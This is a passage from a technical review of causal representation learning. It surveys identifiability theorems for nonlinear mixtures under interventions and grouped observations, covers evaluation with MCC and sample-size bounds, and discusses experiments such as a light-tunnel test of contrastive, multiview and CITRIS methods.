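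Zhang reports that a method based on this condition grouped and ordered 28 measured variables about teacher burnout in agreement with a model experts had proposed. The agreement is encouraging, but the experts' model was itself a hypothesis. The condition is also much less plausible for data that nobody designed to have anchors. Squires and colleagues point out that such conditions rule out mixtures in which every latent variable affects every observed one, which their method can handle by using interventions.

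Restrictions on linear models can also help combine different types of measurement, such as images of some cells and gene readings from others. *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (Sturma, Drton and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which such datasets determine the joint distribution of all the measurements and the latent graph they share, even though no cell was measured in both ways.

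## Nonlinear mixtures of causally related latent variables

If the mixing function f is nonlinear and the latent variables cause one another, a single dataset is of little use for identifying them. The Darmois construction transforms the data into independent variables, so a model with no causal arrows between the latent variables always fits. In a linear model, ICA could at least recover the true noise terms, but here it cannot recover even those. Most identifiability theorems therefore rely on data from several environments that share the same f.

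We can follow most of the arguments in one small example. Let x be a microscope image of a cell, and let z₁ and z₂ be the activity of two processes inside it:

z₁ := e₁

z₂ := z₁² + e₂

x = f(z₁, z₂)

The noise terms are independent standard Gaussians, and f can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse.

### Causal component analysis: a known graph

Liang and colleagues study an intermediate problem they call causal component analysis, in which the analyst knows the latent graph and which latent variables each experiment changed.

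Impossibility results for causal component analysis carry over to causal representation learning (CRL). Each relies on a rival model with the correct graph, and an analyst who doesn't know the graph has to consider that model too. A uniqueness proof doesn't rule out rivals with other graphs, but it still removes a large part of the difficulty. Liang and colleagues point out that there are only finitely many graphs for a given number of variables, but usually infinitely many ways to mix the variables.

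Suppose we have three datasets. The first has no intervention. In the second, the mean of z₁ is 1 instead of 0. In the third, a perfect intervention replaces the second equation with z₂ := −1 + e₂. Let v₁ and v₂ be the latent variables of a rival model with the same graph.

1. If we subtract the first dataset's log-density of x from the second's, the Jacobian term cancels, as in time-contrastive learning, and so does the equation for z₂. Only z₁ − ½ remains.
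2. In the rival model the same difference depends only on v₁. Therefore z₁ is a function of v₁ alone.
3. In the third dataset z₁ and z₂ are independent, and so are v₁ and v₂. For each value of v₁, the map from v₂ to z₂ must turn one fixed distribution into another. Only one increasing map and one decreasing map do this, so the map cannot vary with v₁, and z₂ is a function of v₂ alone.

The rival model's variables are therefore distorted copies of the true ones, and no method can remove the distortions without further assumptions. The second step works only if an intervention changes the slope of its target's log-density almost everywhere. The same assumption ruled out the shared flat square in the earlier counterexample by Liang and colleagues.

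The third step fails for soft interventions. If the third dataset had z₂ := ½z₁² + e₂ instead, the rival v₁ = z₁, v₂ = z₂ + z₁ would fit all three datasets with the same graph. For d latent variables, Liang and colleagues prove that, together with data without interventions:

- One perfect intervention on each variable determines every variable up to a distortion.
- One soft intervention on each variable determines every variable up to a mixture with its direct and indirect causes.
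- Perfect interventions on d − 1 variables are not enough if the remaining variable has a cause. Without the third dataset, z₂ + z₁ could again take the place of z₂.

More soft interventions help only partly. For the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, six sufficiently varied soft interventions on z₃, plus one each on z₁ and z₂, remove z₁ from the recovered version of z₃ but leave z₂ in it. Liang and colleagues also study experiments that change several variables at once. With one perfect intervention on z₁ and three on z₂ and z₃ at once, one can separate the pair from z₁, but not z₂ from z₃.

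If the sources have no arrows between them, fewer interventions are enough. The sources are then independent even in the dataset without an intervention, so the third step applies to the one source that no intervention changed. Liang and colleagues prove that nonlinear ICA with d sources needs exactly d − 1 interventions of this kind, or d datasets in total. Ten sources therefore need 10 datasets, compared with 21 under the general theorem on auxiliary variables. Fewer datasets are enough because the result makes a stronger assumption, that each intervention changes only one source. The analyst doesn't have to know which one, as long as it is a different source each time.

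### Why one intervention cannot orient a latent pair

If we could measure z₁ and z₂ directly, and nothing hidden affected both, one experiment would show which one causes the other. Raising the mean of z₁ from 0 to 1 raises the mean of z₂ from 1 to 2, so z₁ must be the cause.

If we observe only x, we can't determine the causal direction from the same experiment. We can define v₁ = z₁ and v₂ = z₂ − z₁². Then v₂ equals e₂ with or without the intervention on z₁, and it is independent of v₁. Because the mixing function is unknown, a model with no arrow between v₁ and v₂ also fits both datasets. Its mixing function, f(v₁, v₂ + v₁²), includes the effect of z₁ on z₂.

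A perfect intervention on z₂ reveals the error. If the intervention sets z₂ to −1 + e₂, then v₂ becomes −1 + e₂ − z₁², which depends on v₁. In a model without arrows, intervening on one variable cannot make the two dependent.

In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) prove that these three datasets are enough to identify two latent variables, whatever smooth functions relate the variables to each other and to x. They assume faithfulness. The analyst must know which dataset has no intervention, but doesn't need to know which variable each of the other two experiments changed.

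Because the targets are unknown, we must also consider a rival model in which they are swapped. In this model, v₁ causes v₂, the experiment on z₂ is an intervention on v₁, and the experiment on z₁ is an intervention on v₂. The ratio of the new density of z₂ to its old density given z₁ must then be a function of v₁. Intervening on v₂ doesn't change the distribution of its cause, v₁, so the experiment on z₁ shouldn't change the distribution of this ratio. In our example, it changes the average of the ratio's logarithm from −3 to −7.5, which rules out the rival model.

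Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the two distributions differ, which they call a genericity condition. They argue that it could fail only if the original and changed mechanisms happened to be tuned to each other. The assumption seems reasonable for randomly chosen mechanisms, though nobody can check it without already knowing the latent variables.

With n variables, there are n! − 1 wrong ways to match the experiments to the variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough, but their theorem for any number of variables uses two different perfect interventions on each. The analyst must know which two datasets share a target, as might happen if a laboratory runs one procedure at two settings. The ratio of the two densities in a pair depends only on the target variable, so it identifies that variable up to a distortion. This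 theorem doesn't need data without interventions.

This theorem assumes more knowledge of the intervention targets than the word "unknown" suggests. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target amounts to knowing the targets, up to the names of the variables. A 2023 theorem by Buchholz and others needs only one perfect intervention per variable and allows any smooth mixing, but it requires a linear Gaussian latent model.

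Because each variable keeps an unknown distortion, we can't predict the outcome of an intervention in natural units, but we can still compare the strengths of arrows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure an arrow's strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution and the one we would get by cutting the arrow and feeding the effect an independent copy of the cause. These distortions don't change the divergence.

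### What an intervention does to the score

In an acyclic model without hidden common causes, log p(z) is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term contains only that variable and its direct causes. An intervention on a variable replaces its term, so the score changes only in the components of that variable and its direct causes. Varici and colleagues based a method for linear mixtures on this fact and extended it to general mixtures.

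For our example, add a fourth dataset with a second perfect intervention, z₂ := e₂. The scores differ as follows:

| Comparison | Change in the z₁ component | Change in the z₂ component |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on z₁, minus no intervention | 1 | 0 |
| First perfect intervention on z₂, minus no intervention | −2z₁(z₂ − z₁²) | −1 − z₁² |
| Second perfect intervention on z₂, minus the first | 0 | 1 |

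The second row has two non-zero entries because z₁ causes z₂. In the third row, both interventions remove the effect of z₁ on z₂, so only the z₂ component changes.

If a representation mixes the latent variables, its score changes in too many components. With v₁ = z₁ and v₂ = z₂ + z₁, for example, the third row becomes (−1, 1). Varici and colleagues therefore search for the representation whose score changes have the fewest non-zero entries across pairs of datasets with the same target. They need to estimate the scores of the observations only once. For each candidate, they can then compute the latent score changes by multiplying the differences between those scores by the transposed Jacobian of the candidate's map from latent variables to observations.

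Varıcı and colleagues prove that two perfect interventions per variable, together with data without interventions, determine the variables and the graph under any smooth mixing. Their theorem doesn't assume faithfulness or require the analyst to know which two interventions target the same variable, as the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues does. If the analyst knows these pairs, the variables can be recovered without the intervention-free data, and so can the graph under a weak form of faithfulness. The proof gives an algorithm, but it requires accurate estimates of the scores (the gradients of the log density), which are hard to obtain in many dimensions.

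Varici and colleagues also show that we can predict the result of combining two interventions without finding any latent variables. If the interventions have different targets, each adds its own change to the log-density, so

log p₁₂(x) = log p₁(x) + log p₂(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the density without interventions and p₁₂ the density with both. The formula contains only densities of the observations. So if a model correctly predicts the effect of two drugs given together, that alone is poor evidence that it has found the causal variables.

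### Soft interventions and surrounding parents

Ng and colleagues point out that soft interventions are common in genetics. Moran and Aragam describe Perturb-Seq experiments, in which researchers delete a gene, or reduce or increase its activity, and then measure the activity of all genes in single cells. The latent variable of interest may be a programme of genes that act together, and even deleting one gene might only weaken whatever controls that programme. Jin and Syrgkanis add that in single-cell data an intervention can be a mixture of perfect and soft, and sometimes reverses an arrow.

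As in linear models, soft interventions can leave a variable mixed with its surrounding parents. These are the variable's direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable directly affects. Varici and colleagues introduced this idea for linear mixtures.

The chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, with z₃ := z₂² + e₃, shows why these causes are special. Replacing z₂ with v₂ = z₂ + z₁ turns the last equation into z₃ := (v₂ − z₁)² + e₃, which requires a new arrow from z₁ to z₃. An analyst who can determine the graph can therefore reject the replacement. If z₁ already affected z₃ directly, it would be a surrounding parent of z₂, and the replacement would add no arrow and could not be detected. A variable without effects is the worst case, since all its direct causes surround it. In the original chain, z₃ therefore stays mixed with z₂.

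Jin and Syrgkanis study soft interventions that come in groups, with each group targeting a single variable. They prove that, under any smooth mixing, sufficiently varied interventions of this kind determine the graph exactly and every variable up to a mixture with its surrounding parents. They also prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable, because every model that meets their conditions has an alternative that the data cannot distinguish from it, in which each variable is mixed with all its surrounding parents. Assuming faithfulness does not rule out this alternative.

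This is true even when a soft intervention is arbitrarily close to a perfect one. In the two-variable example, suppose the experiment reduces the influence of z₁ on z₂ to a hundredth of its former size. The rival v₂ = z₂ + z₁ still fits, because z₁ can have a larger influence on v₂ than on z₂ after the experiment. As in the linear case, only knowledge of the experiment itself can rule out the rival.

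### Environments that change many things at once

The theorems so far assume that each experiment changes one variable, or a known group of variables. Ng and colleagues drop this assumption for nonlinear mixtures. An environment may change any number of latent mechanisms, softly or perfectly, and the analyst doesn't need to know which. Instead they restrict the latent model. Each variable must be a function of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise:

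zᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of zᵢ) + eᵢ.

The functions and noise variances may differ between environments, but the graph must stay the same. A second version lets the spread of the noise depend on the causes. Because f can absorb a transformation of each variable, the noise only needs to be additive and Gaussian after some such transformation, provided the transformation is the same in every environment.

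An earlier theorem by Zhang and others (2024) used second derivatives of the log-density. The derivative with respect to zᵢ and zⱼ is zero everywhere exactly when the two variables are independent given all the others. These derivatives can be used to find which variables are neighbours, but not the directions of the arrows. For z₁ → z₂ ← z₃, all three variables are neighbours of each other, because z₁ and z₃ become dependent once we know z₂. Each recovered variable may still be a mixture of all three.

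Ng and colleagues find the directions with third derivatives. In our two-variable example, the second derivative of the log-density with respect to z₂ is −1 everywhere, so all its higher derivatives are zero. The second derivative with respect to z₁ is −1 + 2z₂ − 6z₁², which varies. In an additive Gaussian model, a variable without effects always has a constant second derivative, so the analyst can use this property to find one. The analyst then connects it to its neighbours, which must be its causes, and repeats the search among the remaining variables.

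The analyst has only a candidate representation, in which these derivatives appear mixed together. Each additional environment supplies another equation in the same unknowns, as in ICA with auxiliary variables. The proof uses at least

3d + 3E + T − 2S + 1

environments for d latent variables, where E is the number of neighbouring pairs, T the number of triangles among them, and S the number of variables without effects. That makes 8 environments for our two variables and 56 for a chain of ten.

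Like Jin and Syrgkanis's result, this one recovers the exact graph and each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents. For z₁ → z₂ ← z₃, this separates z₁ and z₃ completely but leaves z₂ mixed with its two causes. The first published version claimed a finer recovery than Jin and Syrgkanis's, but a 2026 revision withdrew the claim.

The environments must also differ in enough ways. Ng and colleagues show that this condition holds with probability 1 for a three-variable chain if the noise variances and the weights of the neural networks relating the variables are random. The condition fails if the latent equations are linear in every environment, because all the third derivatives are then zero. So this theorem does not include the linear theorems as a special case.

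### Grouped observations instead of environments

*Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (Morioka and Hyvärinen, 2024) requires only one dataset and no interventions. It assumes that the observed variables fall into known groups, each with its own latent variables and mixing function. For example, a laboratory might measure how accessible each cell's DNA is, how active its genes are and how much of each protein it contains. Each of these three sets of measurements would be a high-dimensional mixture of its own latent variables, so the latent variables for proteins would not contribute directly to any DNA measurement.

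The log-density of the latent variables has two parts. The first can describe any dependence within each group. The second is a sum of terms λφ(s, s′) over pairs of variables from different groups, where the function φ is the same for all pairs and only the strength λ varies.

If we differentiate the log-density of the observations once with respect to a DNA measurement and once with respect to a protein measurement, every term that involves only one group disappears, including the Jacobian terms of all the mixing functions. Only the influences between these two groups remain, which contain enough information to recover the latent variables up to order and distortion. Each group in effect serves as an auxiliary variable for the others. To estimate the model, Morioka and Hyvärinen train a network to distinguish real samples from shuffled ones, which combine the DNA measurements of one cell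 with the protein measurements of another.

Dependence between groups now helps identify the latent variables. If the groups were independent, every derivative between groups would be zero, and each group would be an ordinary nonlinear mixture with no identifiable latent variables. The theorem therefore requires every latent variable to have a link to another group, and the patterns of links within a group to differ enough. It also requires φ to be asymmetric and sufficiently complex, which excludes linear Gaussian models.

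Under further conditions, the data also determine the arrows between groups, even if these form cycles, but only up to reversing all the arrows between two groups. This ambiguity remains because swapping the two arguments of φ and reversing the arrows gives the same density. Background knowledge, such as that genes determine proteins, can resolve it. Finding the arrows within each group requires a separate causal discovery method.

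The grouping is often easy to justify because the analyst knows which instrument produced which numbers. A single φ for all pairs is harder to believe, because it means that all influences between groups have the same form and differ only in strength.

### How much of this is about causality?

In 2024 Yao and others proposed a common explanation for results of this kind. As Varici and colleagues summarise it, methods that use interventions and methods that use several views of the same scene all rely on something that stays invariant to align a representation with known symmetries of the data. This suggests that invariance, more than causality, makes the latent variables identifiable.

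The proofs above largely support this. In the first example, we recovered z₁ because one difference of log-densities depended on z₁ alone. It did not matter that z₁ was a cause, or that an experimenter had changed it; a change in the weather with the same effect on the distribution would have worked too. The proof for grouped observations relies on which variables enter each mixing function, and its first theorem doesn't need the arrows to have a direction.

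Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, make explicit a step shared by identifiability proofs for nonlinear ICA, CRL and models of drug combinations. For each environment, they take the difference between the latent log-density there and in a reference environment. If two models fit the same data, the map between their latent variables must preserve all these differences. Each theorem then needs its own argument to show that few maps preserve them. Two models that agree on all the observed environments also agree on a new one exactly when the map between them preserves the new environment's difference from the reference.

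Causality still gives us a reason to expect an experiment to change only one or two terms of the log-density, which would be a strange coincidence for arbitrary coordinates. It also determines which coordinates we want. The variables z₁ and z₂ − z₁² are independent and contain the same information as z₁ and z₂, but an experimenter who blocks the second process sets z₂, not z₂ − z₁². According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, the distinguishing feature of causal variables is that interventions act on them.

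### Hidden common causes among the latent variables

All the variables here are latent, so it is not obvious what a hidden common cause would be. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that we can always restore causal sufficiency by adding the common cause to the latent variables. Their theorem assumes that the analyst knows how many latent variables are needed. But adding one may conflict with the assumption that f is invertible. If temperature affects both processes in our cell and leaves no other trace in the image, then two numbers determine the image, and f can't have an inverse for three latent variables.

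The alternative is to leave temperature out and accept that z₁ and z₂ are dependent for reasons other than the arrow between them. Some theorems on recovering the variables still hold in this case:

- Independently modulated component analysis allows any dependence that stays the same in every environment.
- The result of Morioka and Hyvärinen allows any dependence within a group, so a hidden cause of two variables in one group does no harm, at least if neither variable has causes in other groups.
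- Known pairs of perfect interventions should also still work. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future research, but a perfect intervention cuts its target off from hidden causes as well as from latent ones. The other variables respond to the target in the same way in both datasets of a pair, so the density ratio within the pair still depends on the target alone.

Comparisons with the dataset without interventions are less robust. In that dataset, z₂ carries information about the temperature and therefore about z₁. Once an experimenter sets z₁, z₂ no longer carries information about it, so the density ratio for an intervention on z₁ depends on z₂ too. This undermines the theorem of Liang and colleagues with one intervention per variable and the two-variable theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues. Soft interventions have the same problem even when we compare them with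 one another, because they leave the temperature's influence in place. An analyst who looks at the score would see the z₂ component change and mistake z₂ for a cause of z₁.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues also needs causal sufficiency, since its rule for finding a variable without effects assumes independent noise terms.

Even if we recover every variable correctly, hidden causes can mislead us about the graph. In the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, suppose that higher z₁ raises z₂, and that a hidden temperature raises both z₂ and z₃. If two cells have the same z₂ but one has a lower z₁, something else must have raised its z₂. That was probably the temperature, which would have raised z₃ too. So z₁ and z₃ are dependent given z₂, even after a perfect intervention on z₁. Under causal sufficiency, this dependence would prove that z₁ affects z₃ directly, so an analyst who assumed causal sufficiency would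 wrongly draw an arrow from z₁ to z₃.

Perfect interventions can expose this mistake. z₁ and z₃ become independent when an experimenter sets z₂, which rules out an arrow between them unless influences cancel. More generally, if z₁ and z₃ are dependent after a perfect intervention on z₁, then z₁ influences z₃ directly or indirectly, even if there are hidden causes. It is harder to tell direct influences from indirect ones, or to measure their size. The methods for linear models with hidden common causes don't apply directly, because each recovered variable has an unknown nonlinear distortion.

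Morioka and Hyvärinen tested hidden common causes only in simulations. In 2024 they added cycles and as many hidden causes as latent variables. Their method needed more samples but still recovered the variables and the arrows between groups reasonably well. Their theorem on arrows doesn't cover this setting.

### What each theorem requires

All the theorems in the table assume smooth mixing functions with smooth inverses, and all recover the latent variables only up to distortion. If the analyst doesn't know which variables the interventions target, the order of the recovered variables is also arbitrary. In the table, d is the number of latent variables, and the dataset counts include the dataset without interventions when the theorem needs one.

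| Theorem | Main assumptions | Environments | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, perfect interventions | Known graph and targets, one intervention per variable | d + 1 | Every variable |
| Liang and colleagues, soft interventions | Known graph and targets, one intervention per variable | d + 1 | Every variable, mixed with its direct and indirect causes |
| Liang and colleagues, nonlinear ICA | Independent sources, one changed at a time | d | Every source |
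| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | One perfect intervention per variable, faithfulness, genericity | 3 | Both variables and the graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Known pairs of perfect interventions, faithfulness | 2d | Every variable and the graph |
| Varici and colleagues | Two perfect interventions per variable, unknown pairs | 2d + 1 | Every variable and the graph |
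| Jin and Syrgkanis | Groups of varied soft interventions, one target per group | Several per variable | The graph, and every variable mixed with its surrounding parents |
| Ng and colleagues | Additive Gaussian noise, nonlinear latent equations, faithfulness, any targets | At least 56 for a chain of ten | The graph, and every variable mixed with its surrounding parents |
| Morioka and Hyvärinen | Known groups with separate mixing, one form of influence between groups | 1 | Every variable, and the arrows between groups up to reversal |

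## Experiments: finite data, wrong assumptions and real systems

The theorems assume that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the observations and that the model is exactly right. In practice, analysts have finite samples from systems that fit the model roughly at best, and their training algorithms can settle on a poor solution even when the data determine a good one.

### How to score a recovered representation

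When experimenters know the true latent variables, they usually compare them with the recovered ones by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, define it for d variables as

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σ |ρ(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|.

Here π pairs each true variable zᵢ with a different recovered variable, and ρ is the ordinary correlation. The formula uses the best pairing because the order of the recovered variables is arbitrary, and the absolute value because their signs are arbitrary.

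The score is easiest to interpret when the true variables are independent. Suppose there are two true variables, z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1 and with correlation r between them, and consider two bad representations. One outputs z₁ twice and omits z₂. The other outputs the mixtures 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂.

| Correlation r | MCC of z₁ twice | MCC of the blends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
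| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

At r = 0.9, a representation that has lost one of its two variables still scores 0.95. The artificial blends of Joshi and colleagues could reach 0.97 for the same reason. R², another common score, has the same weakness. It is the share of a true variable's variance that a regression on the recovered variables explains, and at r = 0.9, z₁ alone explains 81 per cent of the variance of z₂.

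The MCC can also be too low. Most theorems on nonlinear mixtures allow an unknown distortion of each variable, but if z is standard Gaussian and a method returns z³, the correlation between them is only 0.77. A rank correlation, which compares the order of the values, would be 1.

Experimenters who control the true variables can draw them independently for the final test, even if they were correlated during training. This prevents a variable from scoring well merely because it is correlated with another. However, the test then includes combinations of values that were rare in training, which may partly explain a low score.

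### Few environments and finite samples

For linear mixtures of causally related variables, d latent variables need d interventions in the worst case if each intervention targets one variable. Lee and colleagues reduce this to about log d by intervening on several variables at once. For any two latent variables, one environment must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. An intervention here holds its targets constant, which removes both their own noise and the influence of their causes.

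Four such environments are enough for six variables if the experimenter holds each variable constant in a different pair of environments. For example, only the variable held constant in environments 1 and 2 varies in both environments 3 and 4. In each of those last two environments, the observations fill a three-dimensional space spanned by the mixing matrix columns for the three variables that vary there. The two spaces share only one line, which gives the direction of the column for the variable that varies in both. Ten environments are enough for 252 variables in this way. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which variables were held constant in each environment, and can work this out from the dimensions of these intersections.

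Recovering the graph requires two more datasets, both without interventions. Each variable's noise variance must change by a different factor between them. The noise terms can then be found by solving an eigenvalue problem, as in several earlier proofs.

Lee and colleagues also show that, with n samples and p observed variables, the typical error in a column of the mixing matrix is at most a constant times √(r log(pn)/n), with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn). Here r is the largest number of latent variables that vary in any intervention environment. Halving this bound takes about four times the data, compared with sixteen times under the earlier bound. The estimated graph is exactly right if every non-zero effect is larger than a constant times d√(log(pn)/n), so the required sample grows roughly with d² but only logarithmically with p.

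These rates depend on the assumption that x = Gz holds without measurement noise. In the example, every observation from environment 3 lies in the three-dimensional space, and three observations in general position are enough to find it. The analyst could therefore compute the mixing matrix exactly from a few samples, so the first bound is correct but far too loose. With measurement noise, the observations would no longer lie in this space and the theorem would not apply.

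The bound for the graph is more informative because it involves variances that the analyst has to estimate. But its constant contains the cube of the ratio between the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance matrices. If that ratio is 10 instead of 1, the number of samples required for the guarantee is a million times larger. Lee and colleagues report no simulations, so it is unclear how much data the method needs in practice.

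### Sample sizes for nonlinear ICA

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims to fully determine how many samples are needed for nonlinear mixtures with an auxiliary variable. According to the main theorem, bringing 1 − MCC below ε takes a number of samples proportional to d/(ε²Δ), and no method can do better. Δ measures how much the source distribution differs between values of the auxiliary variable.

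The proof does not establish this rate. It requires the gap between the trained network's loss and the best possible loss to shrink like d/n, but the inequality meant to show this contains a larger term, proportional to √(d/n), which Jiang drops in the last line. If we keep the term, the remaining steps give a sample size proportional to 1/ε⁴, the slower rate that Jiang set out to improve. Halving the error would then take sixteen times the data instead of four times.

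The condition Δ > 0 is also too weak. It holds for Gaussian sources whose means change but whose variances don't, and rotated sources fit such data equally well, however many samples there are. The argument that no method can do better is based on problems that differ only in the signs of the mean shifts, and on the false claim that an accurate method must find those signs. The MCC doesn't depend on signs, so a method can score 1 without finding any of them.

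Jiang's simulations do not support the predicted rate. With ten sources, increasing the sample size from 500 to 10,000 should have reduced the error by 78 per cent. Jiang tried 15 training set-ups, and in the best one the fitted trend in the error fell by less than 0.5 per cent. In the first six, the error rose. Jiang attributes this to imperfect training. The error did fall when training started near the true solution, but only from 0.58 to 0.51.

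Another simulation appears to confirm that the required sample size grows in proportion to d, with exactly 500 samples per source for an error of 0.10, or 5,000 samples for ten sources. But a further experiment with ten sources, 5,000 samples and the same Δ gave errors between 0.53 and 0.65, which mostly grew with longer training. The score is also unusual because it lets several recovered variables be matched to the same true source, so a network that output one source ten times would score 1. These problems make the numbers a poor basis for planning a study.

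*Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (Aragam, Lyu and Yang, 2026) proves less, but under assumptions that do identify the sources. The latent variables are independent standard Gaussians, the observations contain Gaussian noise, and each environment shifts the mean of one latent variable. The fitted model specifies which variable each environment shifts and by how much, which rules out rotated sources. The ratio of the shifted density to the original one depends only on the shifted variable, so any map that preserves both distributions must leave that variable unchanged.

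As the sample grows, the trained network converges to the true mixing function. It can then generate data for combinations of shifts that never occurred together in training. The theorem gives no explicit convergence rate, and there are no experiments. It also applies only to latent variables that don't cause one another, so it does not yet cover causal representation learning.

### Small violations with small effects

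More data cannot repair a wrong assumption, but a slightly wrong assumption may do only slight harm. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove this for linear ICA when the mixture is slightly nonlinear:

x = As + ηh(s),

where h is a fixed nonlinear function and η is small. They show that the usual search for non-Gaussian directions still has a solution close to each source, and that together these solutions have an MCC of at least 1 − Cη² for some constant C.

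The result looks better than it is because the drop in correlation grows roughly with the square of the error. If a recovered source equals the true one plus an unrelated error with a tenth of its standard deviation, the correlation is 1/√1.01, or 0.995. Doubling the error lowers it only to 0.981. The error in the source grows in proportion to η. It is also larger for sources that are nearly Gaussian, because the method then has a weaker signal relative to the nonlinear term.

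A second theorem allows strongly curved mixing functions if they nearly preserve distances between nearby points, as when a sheet of paper is rolled up and stretched a little. Among the models that fit the data, the analyst chooses the one whose inverse comes closest to preserving distances, then runs linear ICA on the result. The proof uses a theorem from the study of elastic materials. If a map is nearly a rotation around every point, even a different rotation at each point, then it is close to a single rotation everywhere. The loss in MCC is again at most proportional to the square of the violation.

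This theorem requires independent sources with bounded ranges, and Buchholz and Schölkopf do not study sources that are only approximately independent. The theorem also doesn't give a practical algorithm, because finding the model closest to preserving distances is a hard optimisation problem.

Some mistakes about interventions are harmless in the same way. In the linear example where z₁ affects z₂ with strength 2, suppose an experiment meant to remove this effect leaves an effect of strength δ. An analyst who believes the intervention was perfect recovers z₂ − δz₁ instead of z₂ and estimates the original effect as 2 − δ, or 1.95 when δ = 0.05. An imperfect intervention is therefore almost as useful as a perfect one if the remaining effect is small and the analyst knows that it is small.

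### Small violations that destroy recovery

The guarantees of other theorems fail however slightly their assumptions are violated. In the earlier example of two speakers who move closer together, the method returns equal blends of their voices however little they move, because the movement is the only change in the data. If the loudness of the voices also changed a lot, a slight movement would matter much less.

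Theorems about piecewise-affine mixing functions have a similar weakness, because these functions can closely approximate both true and false solutions. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that polynomials can too.

Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate this with two Gaussian latent variables and a piecewise-affine approximation of the rotation by circles. By the theorem of Kivva and colleagues, the data determine this mixing function up to an affine map. Buchholz and Schölkopf initialized a variational autoencoder with the true mixing function and its inverse, but training moved it to a simple rotation or reflection of the data, which fitted almost equally well. The network's bias toward simple functions outweighed the small difference in fit that the theorem depends on.

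The evidence for independent mechanism analysis (IMA), which requires the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian to be orthogonal, comes mainly from simulations. In *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) mixed five sources with random neural networks of 2 to 20 layers. Each added layer made the columns less orthogonal. Up to about 10 or 12 layers, the true mixing function had a lower IMA contrast than the Darmois solution, so the contrast still distinguished the two.

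They then trained networks to recover the sources, with and without a penalty on the contrast. The penalty raised the MCC, often to nearly 1 for mixtures with few layers. Beyond about ten layers, the average was still higher with the penalty, but the two sets of scores overlapped. Two standard penalties on the size of the network's weights did not help in the same way.

Without the penalty, training made the columns less orthogonal. For two sources, the log-likelihood contains the term −log|sin θ|, where θ is the angle between the columns. This term grows as the columns become parallel, and the full penalty cancels it.

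The test favoured IMA because the random networks used orthogonal weight matrices. The true and false solutions were harder to separate when the weights were drawn uniformly, as was common in earlier studies. The 2024 theorem on nearly distance-preserving functions has since given a guarantee for only part of the IMA class.

### An optical experiment with known inputs

Gamella and colleagues ran a test outside simulation using their light tunnel, a box with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarisers in between. The true variables are the five control inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the polariser angles θ₁ and θ₂.

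The colours affect the pixels almost linearly, except where the image is overexposed. The polarisers dim the light according to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), so the brightness shows how far apart the two angles are. The individual angles are visible only in a ring of reflections from the polariser frames. To check that all five inputs can be recovered from the images, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true inputs. It reached an R² of 0.976 on 500 new images.

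They also built a noise-free simulator, which uses a simple neural network to turn the five inputs into an image and formulas from physics to compute the other sensors' readings. If a method works on the simulated data but fails on the real data, the real mixing function is the likely cause. If it fails on both, the cause may be training, network design or the amount of data.

The first method, contrastive CRL (Buchholz and others, 2023), assumes a linear Gaussian causal model and a noiseless nonlinear mixture. It learns by distinguishing images taken under each intervention from images taken without one. Gamella and colleagues generated the inputs from such a causal model, shifted the mean of one input at a time, and collected 10,000 images for each of the six environments. The method's MCC was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. Its graph error, which counts a reversed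 arrow twice, was 2 on simulated images and 7.6 on real ones. Five random starts gave five very different graphs, even though the method was given the number of arrows.

Gamella and colleagues attribute the problem to noise. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the method has to detect small changes between environments. This explanation is plausible, but the simulator also smooths away some detail in the reflections, so the real and simulated images differ in more than noise. A search over 54 combinations of training settings did not solve the problem.

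The second method, multiview CRL (Yao and others, 2024), needs no labelled interventions. It compares different kinds of measurement to isolate the inputs they share. Here, the three colours affect both the camera and a group of light and current sensors. The method recovered the colours fairly well, with typical R² values of 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue in the search over training settings. It should have discarded the second polariser's angle, which those sensors do not measure, but R² for the angle also reached 0.64. Because the inputs were correlated, we cannot tell from this value whether the method discarded the angle.

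The method failed to recover either angle when the camera was paired with an angle sensor, although this setup looks easier because the sensor's reading is almost a linear function of the angle. The part of the network that processed the sensor reading worked, but the part that processed images missed the angle. The same image network reached an R² of 0.993 when Gamella and colleagues trained it with the true angles. The images therefore contained the information and the network could extract it, but the training objective did not make it do so.

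CITRIS (Lippe and others, 2022), the third method, learns from sequences in which past inputs influence later ones. At every step, the analyst specifies which input an intervention changed, if any. Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps and tested the result on independently drawn inputs, which avoids the problem with correlated variables. Ideally, each group of recovered variables would predict its own input with an R² of 1 and every other input with an R² of 0. The average R² for the right input was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, while the highest R² for a wrong input was above 0.6 on both. They left out the step of the original procedure that uses the true inputs to choose among trained models, because a real analyst would not have those inputs.

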